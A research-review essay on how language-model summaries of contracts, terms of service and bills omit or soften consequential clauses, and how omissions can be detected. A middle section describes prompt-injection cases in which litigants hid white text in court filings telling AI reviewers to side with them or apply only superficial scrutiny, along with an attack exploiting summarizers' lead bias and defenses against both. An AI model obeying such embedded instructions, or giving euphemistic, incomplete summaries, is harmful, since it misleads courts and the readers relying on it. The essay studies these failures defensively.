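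Across the 8,979 sites, the system flagged 10,150 terms, or about one in 190. Tsai and colleagues report that 42% of the popular shopping sites had at least one unfavorable term, not counting the legal ones. We should treat that figure as an estimate. The false alarm rate on ordinary terms must be far lower than the 2.3% found in the test, which would have produced about 44,000 false alarms across 1.9 million terms, more than four times the number of terms flagged. But when so few terms are flagged, even a very low rate can make a large share of the flags wrong.

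### A clause can be in the summary and still be hidden

The $86 subscription also shows how a summary can mention a clause without surfacing it. Here are two invented summaries of the term:

> Your order includes access to our fitness app through a flexible monthly membership.

> Buying this product signs you up for a fitness app that costs $86 every month until you cancel.

The terms broadly support both sentences, so a check for hallucinations would probably pass both. A check for coverage might too, since both mention the subscription. But the first leaves out the price and the renewal and describes an obligation as a benefit, so only a reader of the second would know to close the page. A summary that repeats a document's flattering wording instead of stating the document's effect is a *euphemistic paraphrase*.

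Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2026), in *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*, found real examples in a study of 22 people. The participants used PRISMe, a browser extension in which GPT-4o rates a site's privacy policy and answers questions about it. Afterwards, the researchers examined all 368 answers from the chat. These were the problems that they attributed to the model:

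| Problem | Answers |
|---|---|
| Euphemistic wording | 12 |
| Relevant information left out | 12 |
| Generic answer | 8 |
| Hallucination | 5 |
| Misunderstood question | 4 |
| Mixed signals | 2 |

One participant asked where TikTok would send their data. The answer ended by saying that the data mainly stays within TikTok and goes to "trusted partners to operate and improve the app." The policy doesn't define "trusted partners," so the user can't tell from the phrase who gets the data, yet it suggests there is no cause for concern. Such wording irritated some participants.

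Euphemisms and omissions were each more than twice as common as hallucinations, though each affected only about 3% of the answers. The true rate of omissions could be higher, since an answer that leaves something out often looks complete. Omissions would probably be even more common in summaries, because the participants here told the model what they cared about by asking questions.

The researchers later reran 339 of the questions with a new version that first retrieved matching passages from the policy and told the model to stick to them. It answered 196 questions, and none of the answers contained a hallucination or a euphemism, though five left out relevant information. It declined to answer the other 143, often correctly, because the policy was vague or didn't cover the subject. But in 43 cases the retrieval had failed or the question required reading the policy as a whole. One of these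 questions was about security measures, which the policy did list. Retrieval did much more to prevent hallucinations and euphemisms than to prevent omissions.

PRISMe also does something closer to an unprompted summary. When a user opens a site, GPT-4o chooses its own criteria for judging the policy, scores each from 1 to 5, and shows a smiley based on the average. The smiley is green if the average is above 3. Imagine a policy that scores 4 on four criteria and 1 on the fifth, because the company sells health data:

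average = (4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1) ÷ 5 = 3.4

PRISMe can show a green smiley even when some criteria score below 3. It partly makes up for this by listing every such criterion in a panel, but several participants found it confusing to see a green smiley next to a warning. To check the ratings, the researchers reviewed samples, consulted an ethicist and a lawyer, and compared 20 sites with ratings by volunteers. They did not measure how often the model failed to choose the criterion that mattered most.

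### How much depends on being told what to look for

Tsai and colleagues' comparison is useful because they kept the terms the same and changed only the instructions. Most studies differ from one another in several ways at once, but comparing how much each prompt revealed is still helpful, and two more studies belong in that comparison.

Mridul, Kang and Seneviratne (2025), in *Terminators*, asked GPT-4o to extract every term from OpenAI's terms of service. It missed some when it received the whole document. It then received only a paragraph about the accuracy of the service's output and extracted four terms, more than it had found in that paragraph before. Running several copies of the model on the full document and combining their lists still left gaps, but going section by section helped a lot. This was a small demonstration on one document, with no overall count, but it suggests that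 repeating the same broad request is a weak way to catch what the first attempt missed.

The nearest thing to a test of unprompted judgment is in *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a report on a model specialized in Japanese law. Models received a client's situation and one clause that the other side had proposed. Without a checklist, they had to list the risks for the client, suggest points to negotiate and rewrite the clause. Claude Opus 5.5 graded each response against three to six points from the official commentary on the model contract. Claude Opus 5.5 also took the test itself and covered 47.8% of the points. The specialized model covered 24.0%, although it scored 82.9% on drafting a contract from a list of agreed terms.

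| Study | Task | Newest model | What the prompt gave away | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | Classify single terms | 2024 | A definition | 73% caught |
| Tsai and colleagues | Classify single terms | 2024 | 22 types | 97% caught |
| Liu and colleagues | Copy out a clause | 2025 | The type of clause | 69% returned in full by GPT-4.1 |
| Roy Choudhury and colleagues | Spot altered contracts | 2025 | That there might be a flaw | 55% accuracy at best |
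| Chen and colleagues | Find drafting errors | 2026 | That there might be errors | 65% recall at best |
| Badhe and Tiwari | Classify single clauses | 2026 | Eight types | 95% caught |
| *XLaw-JP-27B* | List the risks in one clause | 2026 | Which clause to examine | 48% of expert points |

The two highest figures come from tests that supplied both a short text and a list of types. Supplying these seems to matter more than using a newer model. An old model with a list caught 97% of unfavorable terms, while a much newer one without a list covered about half of the points raised in the commentary. The tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, and a good lawyer might also skip some of the commentary's points. Opus 5.5 also graded its own answers, which could have raised its score.

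A list of questions isn't enough to make people reliable either. In *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), pairs of annotators read the terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with a list of 59 questions. In 57 of the 354 comparisons, about one in six, only one annotator reported a piece of information, either because the other had missed it or because the one who reported it had wrongly thought it relevant. The annotators did find some terms that could surprise a user. For example, all six services can change without notice, and none offers any assurance that its output is accurate.

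No study from 2026 appears to have scored ordinary summaries of contracts or terms of service for omitted high-risk clauses. The Japanese test gives reason to expect many omissions, because the model missed half of the points even when it received the right clause, a description of the client and a direct question about risks. Someone who pastes in a 30-page agreement and asks for a summary provides none of that help. A risk that a model overlooks in a single clause is unlikely to appear in its summary of the whole contract.

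## Can the author of a document keep a clause out of its summary?

The author of a document can probably keep a clause out of its summary, but nobody appears to have measured how often this works with contracts or bills. The studies described so far used documents whose authors, as far as anyone knows, weren't trying to fool a model. Tsai and colleagues assumed this when they built TermLens. CLAUSE did alter contracts, but it added flaws for models to find rather than hiding valid clauses.

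*Burying* a clause means writing or placing it so that people or software are likely to miss it. An author can do this with ordinary drafting that would hide the clause from any reader, with visible wording that calls the clause standard or balanced, or with text that software can read but people can't see. Only hidden text leaves clear evidence of what the author intended.

### Ordinary drafting

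Lawyers were writing bland headings and spreading a clause's effects across a document long before language models existed. The AI moratorium in the House bill, for example, had a heading about modernizing technology, and the definition that set the moratorium's scope came two pages later. The text doesn't show whether anyone meant to hide the moratorium, but it is equally hard to summarize either way.

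Suppose the bakery's 30-page software contract includes these three clauses:

> 1.14 (page 3, "Definitions"): "Excluded Downtime" means any period when the service is unavailable because of maintenance, a fault in the supplier's or another company's systems, or an event outside the supplier's control.
>
> 9.2 (page 12, "Ending this agreement"): If the service is unavailable for more than 48 hours in a month, the bakery may end this agreement and recover any fees paid in advance, subject to clause 17.4.
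>
> 17.4 (page 26, "General"): Clause 9.2 does not apply to Excluded Downtime.

Clause 9.2 lets the bakery leave the contract, but the other two clauses almost always remove that right, because nearly every outage has one of the causes listed on page 3. About the only exception is an outage in which the supplier deliberately switches the service off.

To report this, a summarizer has to follow the reference from page 12 to page 26, look up the defined term on page 3, work out which outages remain, and recognize that a right with almost no remaining uses is worth mentioning as missing. The last step is the hardest to check for because no sentence in the contract states the conclusion. If a model completed each of these four steps 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would report the problem in about two out of three summaries (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

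A weaker summary would say, "The bakery can leave with a refund if the service is down for more than 48 hours in a month." Someone checking that sentence against clause 9.2 alone would probably accept it. The owner would then believe the bakery has a protection that the rest of the contract in effect removes.

Summarizing in pieces makes this kind of burying more effective. At 400 words a page, the contract is about 16,000 tokens, so software that uses 8,000-token chunks would put pages 3 and 12 in one chunk and page 26 in another. The model would therefore process the right and the exception separately. Summarizing section by section helped GPT-4o list more of OpenAI's terms, but it doesn't help with a clause whose effect is clear only when the sections are read together.

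### An early attack on summarizers

Older summarizers relied heavily on a document's opening sentences, a tendency called *lead bias*. They learned it partly from news stories, which usually put the main facts first. *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2024) tested whether an attacker could exploit this bias to make a model drop a chosen sentence. Its hypothetical attacker plants false stories in several news outlets and wants a fact-checker's automatic summaries to miss them.

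The researchers made small changes to the opening of the first document in a set, ranging from misspellings to paraphrases, or moved text from the top to the bottom. They then measured:

exclusion rate = document sets whose summary lacks the targeted sentences ÷ all document sets

They tested the summarization models BART, PEGASUS and T5, along with GPT-3.5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, on news stories and scientific texts. They concluded that lead bias is a critical vulnerability.

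This is probably the closest existing measurement of deliberate burying, since the attacker was trying to cause an omission. But the attack worked on sentences that a model would normally tend to include. Someone burying a contract clause starts with a sentence that the model may already tend to omit, and can't misspell it without making a careful lawyer suspicious. Position also affects newer models' summaries less, so moving a clause to the back of a contract is probably less effective than it was in 2024.

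### Clauses that call themselves standard

An author can also state a clause openly but describe it reassuringly, for example as customary or fair to both sides. A summarizer might then omit the clause because it seems routine, or repeat the description, so the owner reads about "standard termination terms" and not about the 60 days' notice. But models have a lot of information about what contracts usually contain, so a model might detect that a clause described as standard isn't.

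The most relevant evidence comes from court cases. *AFL-Law* (Malhotra and Dawar, 2026) asked models to decide 100 cases from the Supreme Court of India, first from a neutral description and then with changes that should make no legal difference. One version added an expert cue favoring one side, and another described the case in terms favorable to one side. The study counted how often the model's verdict changed.

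The expert cue changed 37% of Grok 4-3's verdicts and 33% of Llama 4's. Favorable framing had a larger effect, changing 71% of GPT-5.4's verdicts (76% when the model reasoned for longer) and all of Grok 4-20-R's.

With only 100 cases, several of these differences may be noise. The 37% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so we can't say that Grok 4-3 was more easily swayed than Llama 4. Malhotra and Dawar report that extra reasoning made GPT-5.4 more sensitive to framing, but the rise from 71% to 76% is a net change of five cases. The evidence for an effect would be strongest if five cases changed in that direction and none changed in the other. Even then, if both directions were equally likely, all five would change the same way one time in 16. It is safer to conclude that extra reasoning didn't solve the problem.

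The study also measured verdicts, not summaries. When a model has to pick a winner, a small influence may change its verdict in a close case, whereas a summarizer can report a clause without deciding whether it is fair. The framing also applied to the whole case, while a contract's description of one clause might be a few words in 30 pages. The results show that irrelevant wording can change a model's legal judgment, but not how often summaries omit a clause described as standard.

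Other research on framing is mixed. *FRAGILE*, a 2026 benchmark that includes legal judgments, also found that models' decisions were highly sensitive to how a case was told, even when the facts stayed the same. But *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that emotional stories had almost no effect when models applied explicit rules. When models could answer freely, the stories shifted outcomes by −0.8% (confidence interval −4.2% to +2.8%). The effect was also close to zero when the prompt no longer included an instruction to ignore the story.

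One possible explanation is that a rule specifies which facts count, so anything else has less influence on the model's decision. "Summarize this contract" contains no such rule. If so, a document's descriptions of itself influence summaries more than they influence rule-based decisions, and telling a model what to report should reduce that influence, though both points are conjecture.

Nobody seems to have tested how hidden instructions for AI affect contract review. Kancelaria Skarbiec, a Polish law firm, has warned about such wording since December 2025. Its article *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing* (2026) describes the effect as a hypothesis that no controlled experiment has measured.

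### Text that only software can read

A PDF can contain words that readers can't see, for instance because they are the same color as the background. Software that extracts the file's text still passes them to the model with the rest. The model receives the user's request and the document as one sequence of tokens, so it may follow an instruction in the document as if the user had written it. This is called *prompt injection*. Developers train models to resist it, but it still sometimes works.

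In 2025 Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, warned that invisible instructions in a legal brief could bias an AI summary of it, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026). Within about a year, courts in two countries had punished people for trying something similar.

The first case was in Brazil, where a labor court in Parauapebas, Pará, penalized two lawyers on 12 May 2026 for hidden text in a petition. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, calls it the country's first public precedent of this kind. Tom's Hardware reports in *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* that the text asked for only superficial legal scrutiny and that the fine was about $16,000. The court's own AI system flagged the text. Marques, in *Prompt injection*, identifies the system as a tool that all of Brazil's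 labor courts use to help draft rulings.

Koebler (2026) describes a Connecticut case in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against New York Bariatric Group, hid instructions in tiny white type in a motion filed on 24 July. They directed any AI system reviewing the document to agree with him and to work toward reversing an earlier decision by a court clerk. Someone at the court caught the hidden text after noticing extra white space on the page.

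Elliott said he had been auditing the court to see whether anyone read his filings. Judge Walter Spader didn't believe him, partly because Elliott kept hiding messages after the court told him to explain himself. On 6 August, Spader revoked Elliott's permission to file electronically, so he now has to file on paper. The Connecticut court doesn't use AI to review filings, and the hidden text affected no decision. Spader held that "the wrong lies in the attempt", as quoted in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026). He also cited the Brazilian ruling, which he had read in a translation by Google's Gemini.

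Two parts of Spader's reasoning matter for contracts and bills. He pointed out that Connecticut's rules on AI require people to verify a model's output but don't address tampering with its input. He also compared the hidden text to a private message to a judge, which is improper because the other side can't see it and reply. He wrote that Elliott could have addressed the court's AI in visible words. This reasoning doesn't extend to a clause whose visible text describes it as standard, or to the bakery's three scattered clauses, because the other side can read every word of them.

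More cases have followed in Brazil. In June an appeal judge in Paraíba refused to suspend fines totaling R$32,800 against a lawyer, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) reports that Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court fined another lawyer R$5,000 in October. These are only the attempts that someone noticed, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

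The rulings also don't show how well hidden text works. The Connecticut court had no AI system for the text to influence, and the Brazilian system caught it. Techdirt mentions informal tests by lawyers in which some models pointed out the hidden text and others didn't. Both rulings involved attempts to influence a legal dispute, not to keep a clause out of a summary. Hiding instructions in the file would be a large risk for a company that wanted to bury a contract term, and dull drafting would be much safer, because Spader treated the concealment itself as evidence of a malicious purpose.

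### The person who asks for the summary

Like the document's author, the person requesting a summary can skew it, intentionally or not. Questions often contain assumptions, and *FramingQA* (2026) is a benchmark that measures their effect in law, medicine, finance and robotics. Each of its questions names either the right answer or a wrong one. The researchers attribute the resulting errors to models reasoning from a false assumption in the question, which they distinguish from giving in to social pressure.

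A request such as "Summarize the routine terms in this lease" makes this kind of assumption. A model that accepts it may skip the clause about selling the building or describe it as routine. The benchmark tests answers to questions, though, so its results don't show how often this happens in summaries.

Naming a reader in the prompt can also affect which clauses a summary includes, since the clauses that matter most in a lease differ for tenants and landlords. A landlord's agent could ask for a summary of what the landlord needs to know, receive an accurate one, and forward it to the tenant. The tenant would have no way of knowing that the clauses were chosen for the landlord. Anyone who receives a summary from the other side should ask for the prompt or make their own summary.

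### Which defenses have been tested

| Kind of burying | Defense | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drafting | Fill in definitions and cross-references before summarizing | No known test on summaries |
| Clauses that call themselves standard | Remove or ignore the document's descriptions of itself | No known test on summaries |
| Hidden text | Compare the file's text with the visible page | Courts have caught real cases, but nobody has published a detection rate |
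| Hidden text | Tell the model to ignore instructions in the document | Recommended to Brazilian judges without a test |
| Manipulation by one of several sources | Score each source against the others | Tested on web search tasks |

Software can replace each defined term with its definition and copy each clause next to any reference to it. The bakery's right would then read: "If the service is unavailable for more than 48 hours in a month, the bakery may end this agreement and recover any fees paid in advance, unless the cause was maintenance, a fault in the supplier's or another company's systems, or an event outside the supplier's control." The model no longer has to combine text from three pages, but it still has to infer that the exceptions remove most of the right.

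This is harder for bills. Many bills replace a few words in an existing law, so the software would also need that law's text. Substitution also lengthens the document, which is a drawback when the document is already close to the model's limit.

*Ignoring self-descriptions.* The simplest approach is to tell the model to state what each clause does and to disregard any description of the clause as fair or usual. A more thorough approach is to summarize the document twice, once with those descriptions removed, and check whether any clause appears in only one summary. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) used a similar method to study decisions, changing names, credentials or positive and negative wording in 3,000 short scenarios and checking whether the model's decision changed. The same design would work for summaries, but removing the descriptions requires care because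 some have legal effect. In some places, for example, a statement that both parties are experienced businesses affects whether a court will enforce a clause.

*Hidden in Plain Sight*, from the law firm Holland & Hart, advises litigators to inspect filings and discovery materials for invisible text. Software could do this automatically by turning each page into an image, extracting the visible words, and comparing them with the words stored in the file. The warning sign is stored text with no visible counterpart on the page. Invisible text alone isn't suspicious, because many scanned documents contain an invisible copy of their words to make them searchable. If the summarizer receives only the visible words, hidden ones can't influence it.

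*Instructions to the model.* A week before the Parauapebas ruling, the judiciary of the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais issued guidance on hidden text, CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), which lists case summaries among the possible targets. The guidance includes a prompt instructing the model to obey only its user and to report any instruction it finds, who put it there, and whether the model followed it. It also suggests filters that remove hidden text and a second model to check the first one's work. In July, the court system of the state of Acre adopted the guidance in Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026).

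The Minas Gerais guidance relies most on human review. It advises judges to use AI for limited tasks such as summarizing, to keep decisions for themselves, and to have staff read everything the AI writes. Staff should notice if a summary suddenly argues for one side, but they are much less likely to notice an omission, which they could find only by comparing the summary with the case file.

*Scoring sources against each other.* The defense with the best evidence doesn't fit a single contract. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, worked on search engines that combine several web pages into one answer. To judge a page, their system drafts a summary from the other pages and splits it into claims. It then checks whether each page supports or contradicts each claim, and gives the page a score for every other page:

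score = agreement on the same claims − agreement on mismatched claims

Because of the subtraction, a page gains nothing by supporting every claim. Suppose one page supports every claim and another supports 70% of them. The two agree 70% of the time whether the system compares the same claims or mismatched ones, so subtracting one rate from the other gives the first page a score of zero. The system drops pages with low average scores and writes the final answer from the rest. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, this made answers more accurate and more resistant to manipulation.

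The bakery's contract has no other pages to compare it with. A bill might, since journalists, advocacy groups and official bodies often write about the same one. The method judges each page by claims taken from the other pages, so it is good at removing a false claim that only one source makes. But a website that is the only one to report a rider gets no credit for it, even if the report is true.

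## Can an automatic checker notice that a clause is missing?

Software can check a summary for hallucinations one sentence at a time. For each sentence, such as "The supplier answers support calls on weekdays," it looks for a supporting passage in the contract. This procedure can't detect that the personal guarantee on page 22 of the bakery's contract is missing, because the summary has no sentence about it. To notice the omission, a checker has to go through the contract, decide that the guarantee belonged in the summary, and confirm that it isn't there.

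The usual checker is an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to grade another model's output. Models have trouble detecting omissions even in very simple material. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answer keys and had models review them. The models flagged wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. After subtracting false alarms on correct keys, the detection rate was 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions. The result for omissions could be chance, since its confidence interval runs from −1 to 20.

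### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, then asked for the missing lines. Its 4,302 tasks use poems, number sequences and proposed code changes on GitHub. The original and the copy together averaged only 5,000 tokens. Scores are F1, so a model that repeated the whole original would lose points for listing lines that were still there. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2 out of 100.

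To compare deletions with insertions, the researchers added lines from the Harry Potter books to poems and code at the same rate. Three models scored close to 99.5 at finding the added lines in poems and at least 86.2 in code. They did much worse on deletions:

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average | Average with gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 66.9 | 83.3 |
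| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 | 35.5 | 52.1 |

Part of the difference may come from the choice of insertions, since a line of Harry Potter stands out in a poem. A line by the same poet would have been a fairer comparison.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism by which these models draw information from other tokens in their input, because a deleted line leaves no token to draw on. To test this, they put a marker wherever they had deleted a line, which produced the scores in the last column. The improvement fits their explanation, but the markers also make the task easier by showing the model where to look. A summary checker can't use markers, because it would have to know where the gaps were to place them.

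The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may struggle to notice a single missing rider. Reasoning improved scores by only 7.9% and added about 8,000 tokens per task.

We don't know how well current models would do on *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*. The top scores on its website all belong to models from 2025. A related test with pictures suggests that models still struggle to notice what is missing. For *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), researchers edited an essential part out of each of 452 images and asked nine models about it. The models correctly answered 40–70% of the time that the part was not visible, compared with 98% for people. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 47%.

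Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could find the deleted lines. Such a program is the right tool for comparing two versions of a bill. But it wouldn't help check a summary, because a 300-word summary of the House bill leaves out nearly every line, and the checker has to identify which omissions matter.

### Eight judges of clinical notes

The most detailed test of this comes from medicine, where "AI scribe" products turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, each a clean note and a copy with one planted error. They removed the main statement of a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202. Most of their results use 495 of the pairs.

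The researchers had hoped to use clinicians' notes as the answer key. But when a model audited 98 of those notes against the transcripts, it found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of about 7 and 11 per note in the two collections. The researchers therefore had models extract a list of facts from each transcript and repaired the notes to match. The audit was strict, but it suggests that official bill summaries may also be unreliable answer keys.

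The eight judge designs combine three choices. The judge checked either faithfulness alone or faithfulness and completeness, it gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers either asked it once or combined eight answers. They measured how well each design told a flawed note from its clean twin:

paired score = (pairs in which the flawed note gets the lower grade + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

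A judge that guesses scores 0.5. One design graded the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and the same in 63%. Ties count as half, so its paired score was 0.27 + 0.63 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.585.

Across the eight designs, the judges were good at recognizing added or altered content, with paired scores of 0.79 to 0.94, but little better than chance at noticing omissions, with scores of 0.50 to 0.63.

In practice a judge sees one note, with no clean twin beside it. The researchers therefore also measured how often each design flagged notes with omissions and how often it flagged clean ones. The last two rows of this table show the methods that worked better:

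| Checker | Paired score, additions and changes | Paired score, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only, yes or no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, 0–10, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
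| List the facts, then check each one | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks, with reasoning | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Asking the judges about completeness mostly made them flag more notes of both kinds. Asking eight times slightly improved the paired scores but didn't produce a usable detector. An explicit instruction to report omissions did help another judge, raising its detection rate from 13.1% to 25.6% while its false alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. That false alarm rate is still above the 10% that Fox and colleagues consider the most a real product could tolerate.

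They also tried GEPA, software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. One rewritten prompt gained 5.2 points in paired score on the notes used to select it but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on new notes. The judges could not reason before answering during these searches, which turned out to matter.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

Detection improved when the researchers replaced "Is anything missing?" with questions such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" They did this with a pipeline of several steps:

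1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A model removes unsupported and duplicate facts, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact.
4. Software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The pipeline flagged 72 of the 293 notes with omissions (24.6%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 112 clean notes (2.7%). It caught 39.7% of the omissions graded critical in the benchmark.

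One of GEPA's searches had produced a prompt with a similar method, in which the judge lists the transcript's facts and then looks for each in the note, all in a single call. The prompt did badly until the researchers gave the model room to reason. It then caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 58.9% of the critical ones, with 6.2% false alarms. It costs about 5 cents a note, against 45 cents for the pipeline, but it outputs only a score, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact.

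The separate checks account for more of the improvement than the list alone does. On a subset of the pairs, giving a plain judge the pipeline's list raised its paired score for omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. Getting a separate verdict on each fact from a similar list raised it to 0.786.

Other evidence suggests that models can do this last step well. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting minutes, two people and an LLM judge checked whether the minutes contained particular facts. The judge agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other, with Cohen's kappas of 0.76 and 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

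The way software combines the verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. Clean notes covered an average of 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, because one missing fact in about 38 hardly changes the average. At a false alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on average coverage caught 7.6% of the omissions in the subset, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. The bakery summary had the same problem, with a plain recall of 83% even though the guarantee was missing.

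Even the better methods miss most omissions, so a summary that passes may still have one. Suppose that 30 of 100 contract summaries omit a consequential clause, and that the pipeline works as well on contracts as it did on clinical notes. It would flag about seven of those 30 and two of the other 70. Around 80% of its warnings would be right, so they would be well worth reading. But about 23 of the 91 summaries that pass would still have an omission, so passing the check would lower the risk only from 30% to 25%.

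These rates also come from notes with one planted error. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from real products, collected for their companion audit, *One note in three* (2026). The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a known omission and 22.4% of those the audit had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the flagged notes that the audit had cleared may contain real omissions it missed. With a new threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a known omission and 5.2% of the cleared notes, so anyone using such a checker on contracts would have to set its threshold on real contract summaries.

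There are other reasons for caution. Fox and colleagues develop evaluation tools commercially, and they designed the pipeline themselves. They selected ten disagreements between the pipeline and the best of the eight judges. A physician sided with the pipeline in all ten without knowing which verdict was which, but that physician is one of the researchers. Most of the results come from one family of judge models, although a model from another family had the same trouble with omissions. The pipeline was also worse than all eight judges at recognizing added or altered content, so it would have to run alongside a check for hallucinations.

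### Facts that survive elsewhere

Both methods failed when a fact's main statement was gone but the note repeated the fact somewhere else. Of the 57 such notes in the benchmark's main set, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four.

Whether these notes have an omission is debatable, since the fact is still there. Fox and colleagues respond that in 55 of 61 such pairs, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A doctor who looks for a finding in the examination section may not see it in the plan.

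Legal summaries can have a similar problem. Suppose the bakery's summary said, "The supplier may raise its prices once a year, and the owner's guarantee covers any increase." If the checker's question is whether the summary mentions the guarantee, the answer could be yes, even though the owner wouldn't learn what the guarantee is or that the house is at risk. The question has to be about the guarantee's effect, such as "Does the summary say that the owner must personally pay the bakery's debts under this contract?"

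### Agreeing on which facts are critical

The pipeline's rule depends on the severity grades, and models don't agree on those unless somebody defines them. Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that graded the same 171 items agreed on 66% of them. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.177. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement.

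Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric with three tests, applied in order. A fact is critical if a competent clinician would plausibly act differently because of the error, or if the error removes a safeguard or creates a later risk. It is supporting if the error does none of these but materially weakens the record. With the rubric, two models reached a kappa of 0.662.

The rubric probably accounts for only part of that increase. The earlier comparison used two generations of one model family, while the later one used models from different families and 683 items. With the rubric, the original, harder comparison gave a kappa between 0.50 and 0.56. The rubric also made models grade more severely. In one set of items, the share a model called critical rose from 51% to 64%.

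Two models can agree and both be wrong, so the researchers also had a clinician from outside the study apply the rubric to 12 findings from the companion audit. Nine of the grades matched and three were one grade apart, which is encouraging, but 12 findings is a very small sample.

The rubric's first question is close to the test for a consequential clause, but a legal version would also have to specify who the reader is. A missed drug allergy is dangerous whichever clinician reads the note, whereas how much a lease clause matters depends on whether the reader is the tenant or the landlord.

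### Changing a fact to see whether the summary depends on it

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, don't ask a judge for its opinion. They change one fact in the source, leave the summary as it is, and measure how much less likely the summary becomes. This works because a language model can assign a probability to every token of a text, including a text it didn't write:

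L(summary | source) = sum of the log-probabilities of the summary's tokens ÷ number of tokens

change = L(summary | original source) − L(summary | altered source)

omission score = −change

Altering the source makes the summary a much worse match if the summary reports the fact, but should make little difference if the summary leaves it out. A higher omission score therefore means an omission is more likely.

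Take the clause that lets the landlord end the bakery's lease on 60 days' notice if it sells the building, and change "60 days" to "10 days". With invented values, two summaries might score as follows:

| Summary | L, original lease | L, altered lease | Change | Omission score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord can end the lease on 60 days' notice if it sells the building. | −1.20 | −1.45 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
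| The landlord can end the lease in some circumstances. | −1.30 | −1.31 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The vague summary correctly gets the higher omission score. Repeating the calculation with "30 days" and "120 days" and averaging the changes would make the score depend less on any one replacement.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts. Only one summary in each pair states a certain fact. In the published examples, the other summary uses a vaguer phrase, such as "a large share" for "nearly three quarters". The results may therefore apply more to vague details than to clauses that are missing entirely.

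The results are given as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen summary with an omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With 80 summaries of each kind there are 6,400 possible pairs, so an AUROC of 0.825 means that the method ranks 5,280 of them correctly.

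Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters achieved AUROCs of 0.764 to 0.825 using averaged replacements. The best competing method, which uses a small model to judge whether the summary implies the fact, achieved 0.640.

Much of this advantage may come from wording. When the researchers reworded a fact without changing its meaning, the summary's likelihood also changed. Subtracting that effect lowered the AUROC from 0.713–0.779, for the unadjusted version with a single replacement, to 0.591–0.624. That is about as good as using the summary's likelihood alone, with no change to the source (0.581–0.603). The researchers also found construction defects in 12 of the 80 pairs, but leaving those out hardly affected the main results.

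For contracts and bills, the larger problem is that someone must first choose which fact to test, a step that Karkehabadi and colleagues say is outside the method's scope. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it, which suggests that a checker could instead delete each section of the House bill in turn and see which deletions don't change the summary. With 335 sections and about 200,000 tokens per run, that would take 336 runs and roughly 67 million tokens. For a 300-word summary, the resulting list of sections that make no difference would include nearly all of them.

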